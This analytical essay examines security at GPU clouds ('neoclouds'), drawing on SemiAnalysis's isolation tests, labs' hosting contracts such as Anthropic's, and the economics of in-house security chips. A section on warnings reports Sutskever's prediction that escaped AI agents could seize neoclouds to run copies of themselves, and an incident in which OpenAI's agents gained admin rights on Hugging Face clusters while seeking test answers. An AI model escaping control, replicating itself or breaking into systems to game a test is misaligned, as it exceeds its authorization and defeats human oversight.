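SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX. The full tests need at least four servers. An automated audit takes a few minutes and compares the software and firmware versions visible to a customer with the oldest versions free of known serious flaws. Performance tests take a few hours, and reliability tests, which include simulated hardware failures, take a few days. The testers also interview providers and their customers about things customers cannot inspect, such as how the cloud manages firmware.

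Earlier rounds mostly checked whether software was up to date. Between April and July 2026, the testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers and also tried to get out of the space each cloud had given them. Nanos and colleagues say they relied on flaws that others had already published, some more than three years earlier, and on their own knowledge of the equipment, with help from AI models.

A cloud that fails such a test has missed a flaw that a criminal could look up. Passing is much weaker evidence of security, because a state agency would also exploit unpublished flaws.

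### One customer takes over another

The most serious case involved a shared control plane, the set of programs that decides what runs where on a Kubernetes cluster. The provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. vCluster's documentation recommends giving each customer separate servers, but this provider put several customers on the same servers.

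The testers could see the names of other customers' workspaces and details of the underlying servers. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date. Network rules did not reliably block traffic between customers, and the program that receives commands on each server was reachable from the public internet.

None of these mistakes had to be disastrous alone, but together they gave the testers three possible ways to take over another customer's work. The testers built a working version of one in an afternoon. Rather than attack a real customer, they used their first account to run their own commands inside a second account that the provider had set up for them. An attack this quick was well within the reach of RAND's SL2 attacker.

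One of the real customers on the same machines sold public access to open models. Anyone can download their weights, so a thief would have gained little by copying them. A private model there would have been in serious danger, because someone who can run commands where a model is running can usually read its weights. Nanos and colleagues do not report copying anyone's weights.

The provider fixed the problem only after several reminders over a few months. The fix mainly involved upgrading vCluster and following the developers' recommendations, and it required no new hardware.

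### Dashboards, networks and master keys

Another provider collected measurements from all its customers in one monitoring system. Each customer saw charts of its own servers on a dashboard, but the digital key the dashboard used to fetch data could read every customer's measurements. The provider had also set up the testers' dashboard wrongly, so it showed another customer's machine, which led the testers to investigate.

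They found records from banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records showed how busy each GPU was, what customers had named their projects and how many requests their AI models were receiving. A thief could use this information to find the servers worth attacking, though not to rebuild a model.

Two more cases concern InfiniBand, a fast network that joins GPU servers. InfiniBand separates customers with numerical keys. A partition key controls which machines can communicate with each other, and management keys stop an unauthorised machine from changing the network's settings.

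In the first case, the provider had created a private partition for the test cluster but left the default partition active. The testers could see the names of 532 servers and other endpoints belonging to other customers and to the provider, and did not probe further. The provider had also misconfigured a key that protects sensitive management operations. This test seems to date from November 2025, before the main round.

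The 532 hosts are better evidence of carelessness than of a near theft, because seeing a server's name is far from reading its memory. The provider said its engineers had corrected the keys by the end of 2025. In April 2026, its marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the finding, saying it could damage the brand.

In the second case, the provider had broken both the network's isolation and its normal operation. The testers could find 80 machines on the network, but a basic connection test between their own four servers failed. The provider had also left one of the management keys unset. It said it had handed over the cluster in a hurry, before finishing its production checks.

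On the same cluster, the provider also kept one key that gave it administrator access to every server without a password. This fault was less conspicuous but matters more for weights, because anyone who stole the key, or an employee who misused it, could have read whatever the servers had decrypted.

Some clouds also left their BMC networks open to customers. The testers report only learning about other tenants this way, but an attacker who then logged in to a BMC could do far more. At other clouds, the storage servers did not properly enforce who could use which volume.

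Several providers in the tests also still ran NVIDIA container software with a flaw that had been public since 2025. A container is a packaged program that shares its host's operating system. The testers escaped from their containers and gained administrator rights on the virtual machines around them. The virtual machines were a second barrier that still separated the testers from other customers, though the testers did not try to break out of them.

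Nanos and colleagues consider a cloud badly designed if a single missed update or wrong setting can expose one customer's data to another.

### Would in-house chips have helped?

Many of these faults could probably occur even with a hyperscaler's custom chips. A Nitro Card, for example, does not update a customer's container software or choose the right permissions for a dashboard. A neocloud could fix most of them with better staff, better automation and more time before it hands over a cluster.

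In-house hardware can still prevent some mistakes. Nitro, if AWS describes it accurately, rules out both the open BMC network and the operator's master key. A neocloud has to keep avoiding both faults on every server. How a cloud runs its servers therefore matters most for protecting the software that customers share, while hardware design matters more for limiting the operator's own access.

Custom security hardware doesn't ensure that a cloud's software is up to date. Microsoft's Azure has its own security chips and network cards, but one environment that SemiAnalysis tested there ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. SemiAnalysis presents this result beside CoreWeave's, which apparently passed. Another Azure environment met the minimum versions for two important pieces of container software, so the quality of maintenance varies even within one hyperscaler.

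Azure's old driver is less serious than the cross-tenant takeover, however, because it is not an isolation failure. In another published comparison, Azure passed all four version checks, while an unnamed, lower-rated provider failed all four.

SemiAnalysis's published cases are overwhelmingly from neoclouds, so they cannot show how often hyperscalers' isolation fails. Counting publicly reported flaws would not settle it either, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws tends to hear about more of them. Azure and Google Cloud pay six-figure sums for the most serious reports and hold live hacking events. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports. The others offer at most a contact address, so a researcher who finds a flaw there has less reason to look for another.

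### How much weight the tests can bear

The published evidence does not fully support the article's title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Nanos and colleagues leave most of the providers unnamed and do not state how many had each fault. A few very careless providers could account for the worst findings. The companies that host frontier models might be among them or might have done well.

The clusters may also be unrepresentative, since providers supplied them for a rating. A provider might prepare a test cluster with special care or rush one out before finishing the checks, as happened in the second InfiniBand case. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest too, because it sells research about these companies and benefits when customers pay attention to its ratings.

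Still, the individual cases are hard to dismiss. The testers demonstrated the takeover between two accounts with the provider's cooperation. They also gave providers instructions for reproducing the faults, so providers could check any finding they doubted. When a provider was slow or hostile, the testers told its customers and investors, which would be risky if the claim were false.

The evidence on patching is more general. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested followed security announcements automatically, and the others mostly updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. If flaws become public at random times, a cloud that patches every 30 days leaves each one open for 15 days on average. NVIDIA runs a programme that gives members details of some flaws before publication, so a cloud that joins can have fixes ready when those flaws become public.

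Nanos and colleagues argue that monthly patching is no longer enough because openly available AI models make it "trivial" to turn a published description of a flaw into an attack. Their own experience doesn't quite support "trivial", because the open models they used often refused to help or produced attacks that did not work, and the testers wrote much of the code by hand. They also looked for a surge in published flaws in software such as Kubernetes and NVIDIA's GPU driver, but most of their statistics were consistent with no change. Still, a skilled person with a model's help needed only an afternoon for the worst attack, well within the average delay of 15 days.

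### Warnings from Sutskever and Wendell

In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, wrote on X that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity," according to Asianet Newsable. He expects AI agents that escape their developer's control to try to take over a neocloud so they can run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help.

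Such an agent would seek GPUs, but it would also need its own weights to run a copy of itself. It would have to bring the weights from somewhere else or find them already on the cloud. A neocloud that serves the agent's model to customers would have both the weights and the GPUs, so a single break-in there could give the agent both.

Sutskever made a prediction but gave no test results. The nearest precedent is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, where no rule blocked programs that requested dangerous privileges. Neoclouds use Kubernetes widely, and SemiAnalysis found similar mistakes on some of them. But OpenAI said the agents were looking for answers to a test, so the incident does not show that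 they would seek out GPUs.

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, wrote on X in November that he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter ...". *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Wendell found only one provider he would trust with customers' work. Prior infers that it was Nebius, because Nebius had told shareholders that Databricks chose its platform.

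Wendell's account is useful because he was a potential customer with a reason to ask hard questions. But it is one person's summary of private conversations, and he did not name the companies that did badly or say what they got wrong. A salesperson's poor answer might not reflect what the firm's engineers know.

CoreWeave and Nebius describe their security in more favourable terms. Asianet Newsable reports that CoreWeave builds access controls, container security, encryption and network controls into its platform, and that Nebius has added stronger controls and brought in CrowdStrike. These general product descriptions do not address what Sutskever and Wendell alleged, since a company can offer all of these features and still leave a default InfiniBand partition active.

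Inexperience may explain some of the problem. Mark Boost, who runs a rival cloud called Civo, says in Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that well-funded neoclouds may have little experience running cloud services. But he groups CoreWeave with the hyperscalers as having a more mature range of services.

### What changes when one lab rents the whole cluster

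Many of the flaws SemiAnalysis found can be exploited only by another customer in the same data centre, and the largest AI labs often don't share one. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. If no other customer has a server there, an attacker can't rent one and use it to attack Anthropic.

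This is a good reason not to treat the tests as a direct measure of danger to frontier weights. It rules out some of the faults completely, but others depend on equipment and keys that the operator still controls.

| Fault that SemiAnalysis found | Does it still matter to a lab that rents the whole cluster? |
|---|---|
| Shared Kubernetes control plane | No, if the lab runs its own |
| Outdated container software or drivers | Yes, but on bare metal the lab normally has to update them itself |
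| Missing InfiniBand keys | Less, unless the network also connects to the operator's or another customer's machines |
| Open BMC network | Yes; an intruder in the operator's systems could use it |
| Dashboard key that reads everything | Yes, if the operator monitors several sites with one system; it exposes activity, not weights |
| Weak storage permissions | Yes, if the lab keeps unencrypted files on storage it shares with others |
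| Operator's master key to every server | Yes, unless the lab removes it |

Wendell's complaint about physical security also applies fully to a lab that has a cluster to itself. Suresh Vasudevan of the software company Clockwork.io told Computer Weekly that large GPU clusters can have several disruptive failures a day. Repair staff may therefore be among the servers all the time. More GPUs mean more repairs, and each repair gives someone a chance to remove a part that holds data.

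An operator that has misconfigured its shared clusters may also be careless with a private one. The same engineers probably maintain both, often with the same tools and from the same management network. So the tests are some evidence about the operator's competence, even on a private cluster where the fault they found cannot occur. The operator's competence would matter less where the lab can use confidential computing.

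### What labs ask of the operator

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies, and generally give the neocloud only read-only access to its own systems. A zero-trust policy means no person or machine gets access merely by being inside the network. They also report that the security chiefs of newer AI labs now take part in contract negotiations. They describe the market in general and don't name a lab or quote a contract, and individual deals probably differ.

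On bare metal, the lab can install its own Kubernetes and delete any key that the operator left behind. But it also becomes responsible for maintenance, and if it forgets to update its container software, it will have the same vulnerability that SemiAnalysis found elsewhere.

Read-only access is harder to judge because its value depends on what the operator may read. It stops an operator's employee from installing altered software or changing the network's settings, which is a substantial protection, but a thief only has to read the weights to steal them. Access to temperatures, error counts and the state of each power supply is fairly harmless, while access to the contents of memory or an unencrypted drive could expose the weights.

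The rule also has to allow exceptions, because someone must install new BMC firmware and replace broken network cards, and the operator usually has the staff and supplier contracts to do it. A lab could grant the operator access for a few hours, require one of its own engineers to approve each job, and check the signed fingerprints afterwards. CoreWeave's consent system for support staff works roughly like the first two steps.

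A careful contract would therefore need to specify what "read-only" leaves open: who can log in to the BMCs and DPUs, where the operator sends its monitoring data, who may enter the hall, and how the lab can verify that the operator has wiped a drive or card before it leaves. Without technical checks, the lab would be relying on the operator's promises. These can still deter the operator from cutting corners, but the lab might learn of a breach only after the weights have been stolen.

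### Anthropic's hosts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, describes in unusual detail where its models run. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to AWS and $31 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting NVIDIA chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller AI clouds.

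The largest of these sums may go to SpaceX, which is neither a hyperscaler nor a typical neocloud. Anthropic could pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to the prospectus as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. If Anthropic spends the maximum on every contract, about 45% of the money across these deals will go to hosts other than the three hyperscalers.

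SpaceX also develops Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month under the original agreements of May 2026. These covered capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the time.

At Colossus 2, the neighbour may be the operator itself. If Anthropic and Grok's developers use the same InfiniBand network, a mistake like the one that exposed 532 hosts could let one company's engineers see the other's servers, even if the two companies share none. SpaceX may well have built separate networks, and it has a commercial reason to protect a customer that pays billions a month. But a lab would be unwise to rely on a rival's restraint if it can get a technical barrier instead.

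Under the original terms, either side could also end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The companies have since signed further agreements and amended some earlier ones, so the notice period may have changed. If Anthropic ever leaves, thousands of drives and network cards it has used will go back to a competitor, perhaps within three months. Anthropic would first need to make sure that none of them holds readable weights. Encrypting every drive under a key that only Anthropic has would solve most of this problem, because Anthropic could then destroy the key.

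Anthropic tells investors about theft in broad terms. Its IPO filing describes dangers including state-backed hackers, insiders, job applicants with false identities and employees pressured by outsiders, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of these could affect a host as easily as the lab. A spy might find it easier to get hired by a contractor to repair servers in a leased hall than to get a job at Anthropic.

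NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports mainly commercial risks from depending on cloud companies. The big cloud providers sell competing models and might favour them in pricing or access to computing capacity. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct to reduce this dependence. Partners will supply the land and power and operate the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

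Anthropic Direct could improve security as well, if it lets Anthropic choose the network cards, hold the owner's signing keys and set the rules for the building. The partners' staff would still work beside the servers, so they would still have a physical path to the weights. Anthropic would also have to do more of the maintenance that SemiAnalysis found some neoclouds doing badly.

### What a choice of host reveals

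Anthropic's willingness to trust neoclouds with models worth many billions doesn't show that neoclouds are secure enough, because Anthropic has been short of computing power and may have accepted a host that it would otherwise have turned down. It had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, and it took Colossus 1 to relieve the shortage. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports.

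Outsiders also can't safely conclude that labs accept weak security from GPU clouds. A lab can demand private audits, dedicated networks and its own guards, and neither side has much reason to publish the details. It can also keep its most sensitive work elsewhere. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to raise customers' usage limits, including those for its Opus models, so the weights of models it already sells are probably there. Its statement doesn't show where it keeps models it has not yet released.

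The company that signs a lab's contract is also not always the one that operates the data centre. Nscale is one of several companies that supply Microsoft with capacity. Prior reports that Nebius is building capacity for Microsoft in New Jersey and that IREN has brought a data centre online for it. A lab that chooses Azure for Microsoft's security chips would have to ask which data centre will hold its weights.

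It would be more informative if a lab that was short of GPUs turned down available capacity and gave poor isolation as the reason, because it would be giving up GPUs it needed. Wendell's account comes closest, although Databricks was protecting customers' data and he did not say how badly it needed the capacity. A lab could provide similar evidence without embarrassing anyone by publishing the conditions a host must meet for each class of model, along with an outside auditor's confirmation that its current hosts meet them.

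## Does the cost of designing chips keep the gap open?

Better staff and automation could fix most of the faults that testers found on neoclouds' shared clusters, but they could not provide firmware that a neocloud can repair without waiting for a supplier, or a network card with no administrator login. A cloud gets those by designing its own hardware. Designing a chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars regardless of how many the company uses, which rules out in-house design for most neoclouds, but perhaps not for the largest.

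### The break-even number

Suppose a cloud spends a one-off sum $F$ on designing a network card. Each card then costs $c$ to make, while a supplier charges $p$ for an equivalent one. If every server needs one card, designing it in-house is cheaper only when the number of servers exceeds

$$N = \frac{F}{p - c}.$$

If $F$ were $300 million, for example, a cloud with 30,000 servers would spend $10,000 per server on design alone, far more than it costs to buy a card, while a cloud with a million servers would spend $300 per server.

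Published figures for $F$ vary a lot. The consultancy IBS put the cost of designing a chip at $222 million for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process and $436 million for the newer 5-nanometre one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*. Those estimates are probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* reports that IBS's figure for an older process fell from about $310 million to $106 million between its 2014 and 2018 estimates. A similar discount would put a 7-nanometre chip at about $160 million and a 5-nanometre one at about $280 million. The 7-nanometre figures are more relevant here because the DPU maker Pensando used that process for its second chip.

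*NVIDIA BlueField-3 B3220*, a page from the reseller Anafra, lists the DPU's price, $p$, as $4,687. Supermicro originally asked $2,578 for a storage version of the card. A large neocloud that orders tens of thousands of cards surely pays less than a reseller's customers, so the lower price may be closer to what it pays. NVIDIA doesn't publish its manufacturing cost. If $c$ is $1,000, which is a guess, an in-house card saves about $3,700 at the first price and $1,600 at the second.

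CoreWeave doesn't give a server count in its results, but its power supply allows a rough estimate. CoreWeave (2026) reports over 1.7 gigawatts of active power and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. According to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), a GB300 rack draws up to 140 kilowatts and holds 18 compute trays, each of which is in effect a server. If all its active power went to such racks, CoreWeave would have about 220,000 servers. The true number is lower because cooling and storage use some of the power.

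A new card would go mainly into servers that CoreWeave has yet to install. CoreWeave has about 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power still to switch on, and Data Gravity expects racks of the Rubin generation to draw around 250 kilowatts each. At 18 server trays a rack, that is enough power for roughly 210,000 more servers.

AWS is much larger. Amazon said in 2023 that more than 20 million Nitro chips were in use, according to GeekWire's *Inside the AI chip race* (2023). James Hamilton, a senior AWS engineer, writes that some servers have many Nitro cards. If each server has five chips, which is another guess, 20 million chips would equip 4 million servers.

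| Design cost | Break-even if a card saves $3,700 | Break-even if a card saves $1,600 | Design cost per server, CoreWeave (210,000) | Design cost per server, AWS (4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million (7 nm, discounted) | 43,000 servers | 100,000 servers | $760 | $40 |
| $222 million (7 nm, IBS) | 60,000 | 139,000 | $1,060 | $56 |
| $280 million (5 nm, discounted) | 76,000 | 175,000 | $1,330 | $70 |
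| $436 million (5 nm, IBS) | 118,000 | 273,000 | $2,080 | $109 |

CoreWeave's future servers exceed the break-even number in seven of the eight cases. By this simple calculation, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is already big enough to design its own card.

Most of the other GPU clouds have too few servers to make the design cost per server small. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, found that most emerging neoclouds either had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not installed any yet. At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers. Spread over that many servers, even the cheapest design in the table would cost $128,000 per server, nearly half the $270,000 that Patel and Nishball give as the standard price of a complete H100 server.

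### Engineers, years and old cards

The formula treats a card as finished once the design is done, but somebody has to keep fixing its firmware for as long as the servers run. With a yearly upkeep cost $E$ over $y$ years, the break-even number becomes

$$N = \frac{F + E\,y}{p - c}.$$

Pensando had about 330 staff when AMD agreed to buy it, according to Wheeler's *AMD Adds DPUs With Pensando Buy*. If a cloud kept half that many people working on a card after launch, at $350,000 each per year including overheads, upkeep would cost about $58 million a year. Data Gravity reports that CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years. Upkeep for that long would cost about $347 million, more than twice as much as the cheapest design.

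The total is then $507 million. CoreWeave would need 137,000 servers to break even at the higher saving and 317,000 at the lower one. It has enough servers for the first but not the second, so whether it would break even now depends on how large a discount NVIDIA gives CoreWeave, which neither company has disclosed. AWS would pay about $127 per server, far less than it would save.

Old cards may need support for longer than their owners planned. CoreWeave said that rental prices for its Ampere and Hopper chips rose 30 to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Those prices give a cloud good reason to keep old machines running, even Ampere ones, which date from 2020. If it designs a new card for every generation of GPUs, it could soon have three or four to patch at once.

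Designing a chip also takes time, which extra money shortens only a little. A marketing director at the chip-software firm Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. Nafea Bshara, who co-founded Annapurna Labs, told GeekWire that one bug in a manufactured chip adds nine months, because the company has to make a new version. A neocloud that started today and hit one such bug would have its first card in early 2029, when BlueField-4 will already be old.

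Most of the estimated design cost goes to software and verification rather than the circuitry itself. IBS put the total for a large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Even if IBS has the total wrong, the proportions matter for a security card. Engineers use verification to find design mistakes before they become permanent, so a neocloud that cut spending on it could end up with a card less secure than the one it replaced.

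The formula also ignores a benefit that favours the hyperscalers. Hamilton explains that Nitro moves networking and storage work off the main processor, so AWS can rent out every core. That income helps pay for the card, whatever the card does for security. Patel and Nishball note that customers of GPU clouds hardly use the main processor, so a neocloud would earn little from freeing its cores. It would have to justify almost the whole expense on security grounds.

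### What chip designers have sold for

A cloud can also buy a company that already designs such chips, as Amazon and Microsoft did.

| Company | Buyer and year | Price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annapurna Labs | Amazon, 2015 | $350 million, reported | The designers of the second generation of Nitro |
| Pensando | AMD, 2022 | About $1.9 billion | About 330 staff, two generations of DPU |
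| Fungible | Microsoft, 2023 | $190 million, reported | DPU designs and a team of up to about 250 |

Pensando provides the best check on $F$. It had raised $313 million by the time it had two generations of chip and their software, so $300 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of entering this business. Its chief executive said in AMD's (2022) announcement that customers had put more than 100,000 of its cards into production, which works out to about $3,100 of investors' money per card. Spread over 20 million Nitro chips, the same sum would be about $16 per chip.

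A competent, well-funded team can still fail to sell a DPU. Fungible raised more than $300 million, then cut staff, shrank its product range and sold for $190 million, according to Blocks and Files. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft acquires struggling DPU company Fungible for $190 million* adds that the company struggled once NVIDIA, Intel and AMD entered the market. A neocloud's design team would at least have one guaranteed customer, but if its card turned out worse than BlueField, the cloud would have to use it anyway or write off the investment.

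Buying a company doesn't produce a card at once, either. Microsoft (2023) said Fungible's engineers would work on several DPUs, and 22 months passed before it announced one of its own. Meanwhile it was using Pensando's cards, so even Azure bought this component before designing one. GeekWire reports that AWS also started from another company's work, adapting its first Nitro chip from an existing design by the semiconductor company Cavium. A neocloud that buys BlueField now and designs a card later would follow much the same path, several years behind.

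### What CoreWeave could afford

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and expected capital investment of $37 billion to $39 billion for the full year. A $300 million chip programme would be less than 1% of that investment, and about as much as CoreWeave pays in interest each month.

CoreWeave's main difficulty is interest. Its net interest expense for the third quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, and it lost $709 million overall. It owes about $46.9 billion, while the stock market valued the company at about $31.6 billion the day after the results, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Its operating income over the first nine months of the year was only $14 million, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

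CoreWeave has plenty of money available, but much of it is for particular purposes. It lists its sources of funds as financing backed by customer contracts, operating cash flow, and about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits that it expects within three months. Lenders who accept a signed contract as security want their money spent on the servers that will fulfil it, and a chip that might work in three years is poor security for a loan. Unsecured borrowing would suit research better, but CoreWeave's finance chief has ruled out more of it at the parent company through 2027 unless yields fall. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

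Amazon doesn't have this constraint, because it can charge the cost of the next Nitro Card to an existing chip business. That business, which spans Trainium and Graviton and builds on Nitro, brings in more than $25 billion a year at its current rate, according to Schultz in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*. CoreWeave expects its entire business to be bringing in $20 billion to $21 billion a year by the end of 2026.

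CoreWeave could therefore probably pay for a card, but it would be an odd priority. At $350,000 a year per engineer, $300 million would pay for more than 850 years of work. Spending that money on patching, automated checks and management networks would deal with the kind of faults that SemiAnalysis's testers found at neoclouds.

### Sharing the cost

Few neoclouds need to pay $F$ themselves if others will share it. If $k$ companies develop one design together and each spends $I$ on fitting it into its own products, each pays

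$$\frac{F}{k} + I.$$

Caliptra, the open root of trust, works roughly like this for chip makers. Sharing reduces the first term but not the second. Ready-made blocks can still save a lot of work. An Arm executive told Semiconductor Engineering that one partner had saved 80 engineering years on a large infrastructure chip by starting from Arm's designs, which comes to $28 million at the salary assumed above.

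NVIDIA spreads the cost of designing a card by selling the same one to everyone. If it sold a million cards of one generation, even IBS's full $436 million would add only $436 to the cost of each. The rest of the price covers manufacturing, support and profit. A neocloud pays that profit every time it buys a card, but it avoids the risk of ending up like Fungible.

The purchase price can be a bigger obstacle than the design cost. In 2024 Patel and Nishball advised new GPU clouds to leave out the two BlueField-3 cards in a standard server quote. Omitting the cards, choosing a cheaper processor and halving the memory would save $13,600 per server, about 5%. They reasoned that bare-metal customers don't need network virtualisation. That makes sense for performance, but a cloud that took the advice would have only its switches to contain a hostile tenant. Two years later, their colleagues at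 SemiAnalysis were testing whether clouds had locked these cards properly.

So a small neocloud that doesn't buy a DPU will often have to go without one. At Anafra's price, two cards cost about 3.5% as much as that H100 server. An AI lab that wants them could offer to pay the extra cost.

### Oxide's cheaper root of trust

Designing a root of trust is a much smaller job than designing a network card. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, a mask set (the stencils for printing a chip) costs hundreds of thousands of dollars on processes of 90 to 45 nanometres but more than $10 million at 7 nanometres. A root of trust can use an old process because it mostly checks signatures and doesn't have to handle 400 gigabits per second of network traffic.

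A company can avoid even that expense by using a standard chip. Oxide, a young company that designs and sells whole racks of servers, uses an off-the-shelf NXP microcontroller as its root of trust. It also replaced the usual BMC with a simpler controller, and it publishes the operating system that runs on both. A neocloud might do something similar with 20 engineers over three years, for about $21 million. That would be $100 per server if CoreWeave spread it over its next 210,000 servers, but $16,800 per server for a cloud with 1,250.

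Such a company may still depend on its supplier's hidden code, as Oxide did. Oxide bought its root of trust, an NXP microcontroller, much as a neocloud buys a DPU. The chip had serious flaws in code that NXP had built in permanently and Oxide could not rewrite. But Oxide's engineers were able to find the flaws, and the company could publish them.

Another reason most neoclouds would struggle to copy this is that Oxide designs its own boards, so it can decide which chip starts first and what that chip controls. Data Gravity estimates that NVIDIA's products make up more than 92% of a GB300 rack's value. A neocloud that buys a complete rack of this kind may have nowhere to put its own root of trust unless NVIDIA or the server maker cooperates.

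### What dependence on NVIDIA costs

Hamilton told GeekWire that he had urged Amazon to make chips because "if we're not building a chip, we lose control to innovate". He also wanted to avoid depending on other companies for critical parts of a server. Futuriom's *Fungible's Been Bought by Microsoft* (2023) gives a similar reason for Microsoft's purchase, arguing that owning the technology secures a company's supply and shortens the wait for it.

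Neoclouds face nearly the opposite incentive, because they depend on NVIDIA for far more than the network card. NVIDIA makes most of CoreWeave's chips, and CoreWeave's chief executive has said that customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as NVIDIA should fund most of the company's spending in 2027. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024, without offering proof, that many people believed NVIDIA gave preferred allocations of GPUs to clouds that also bought its networking equipment. That belief might make a neocloud hesitate to replace NVIDIA's network card.

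The short seller Jim Chanos calculates that CoreWeave earns about $9.2 million in revenue a year per megawatt. At that rate, if replacing NVIDIA's cards delayed 100 megawatts of new servers by a month, CoreWeave would put off about $77 million in revenue. At 250 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts would power about 7,200 servers, and using in-house cards in them would save between $12 million and $27 million. Even a small chance of such a delay can therefore offset much of the saving.

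Depending on NVIDIA also creates a security risk. NVIDIA decides how long it supplies firmware fixes for an old card, and it may stop while the cloud is still renting out the server. The cloud then has to retire a profitable machine or keep running it with flaws that nobody will fix. AWS can keep patching an old Nitro Card for as long as it is willing to pay its engineers. A neocloud can reduce this risk by requiring security fixes in the purchase contract for at least the six years over which it writes off the server, with longer support available at a set price.

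Amazon still depends on NVIDIA for the GPUs it buys, but it can also use its own chips. Schultz reports that Anthropic's models run on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. An alternative on that scale must help when Amazon asks NVIDIA for a change. A small neocloud asking for the same change can offer NVIDIA very little in return.

### Money, time and the next generation

A neocloud can close part of the gap with an ordinary budget. Adding one BlueField-3 per tray, at Anafra's price, would raise the cost of a GB300 rack (about $5 million) by less than 2%. Independent firmware reviews and a larger patching team also require no new chip, and CoreWeave and many smaller clouds could afford them if their customers insisted.

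CoreWeave would need several years to gain control over the card's firmware, even if it bought a design company tomorrow, and probably more than one generation of cards to do it well. AWS had its own chip in every new server by 2016, so it has had ten years to learn what goes wrong. A neocloud could hire some of the people with that experience, but it would still have to build the signing process, the test equipment and a routine for fixing old cards, and then run them long enough for customers to trust the result.

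Other differences can return whenever the hardware changes. A cloud that has learned to lock BlueField-3 properly must then configure BlueField-4 in its Vera Rubin racks, and outsiders have new firmware to review. CoreWeave was renting out Vera Rubin systems before its protection for weights in use was ready. AWS has the same problem in places, because its proven Isolation Engine runs only on servers with its newest Graviton processor.

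If a new generation arrives every $T$ months and its protections are ready $L$ months later, the newest servers lack them for a fraction $L/T$ of the time. With a new generation every two years and a lag of six months, that is a quarter of the time. Labs probably want to run their most valuable models on the newest servers, but a lab could refuse to load its weights until the protections worked. If it also refused to pay until then, each month's delay on 100 megawatts would cost CoreWeave about $77 million in revenue, more than the $58 million a year assumed above for maintaining a card. CoreWeave would then have a strong commercial reason to hire engineers who could shorten the lag.
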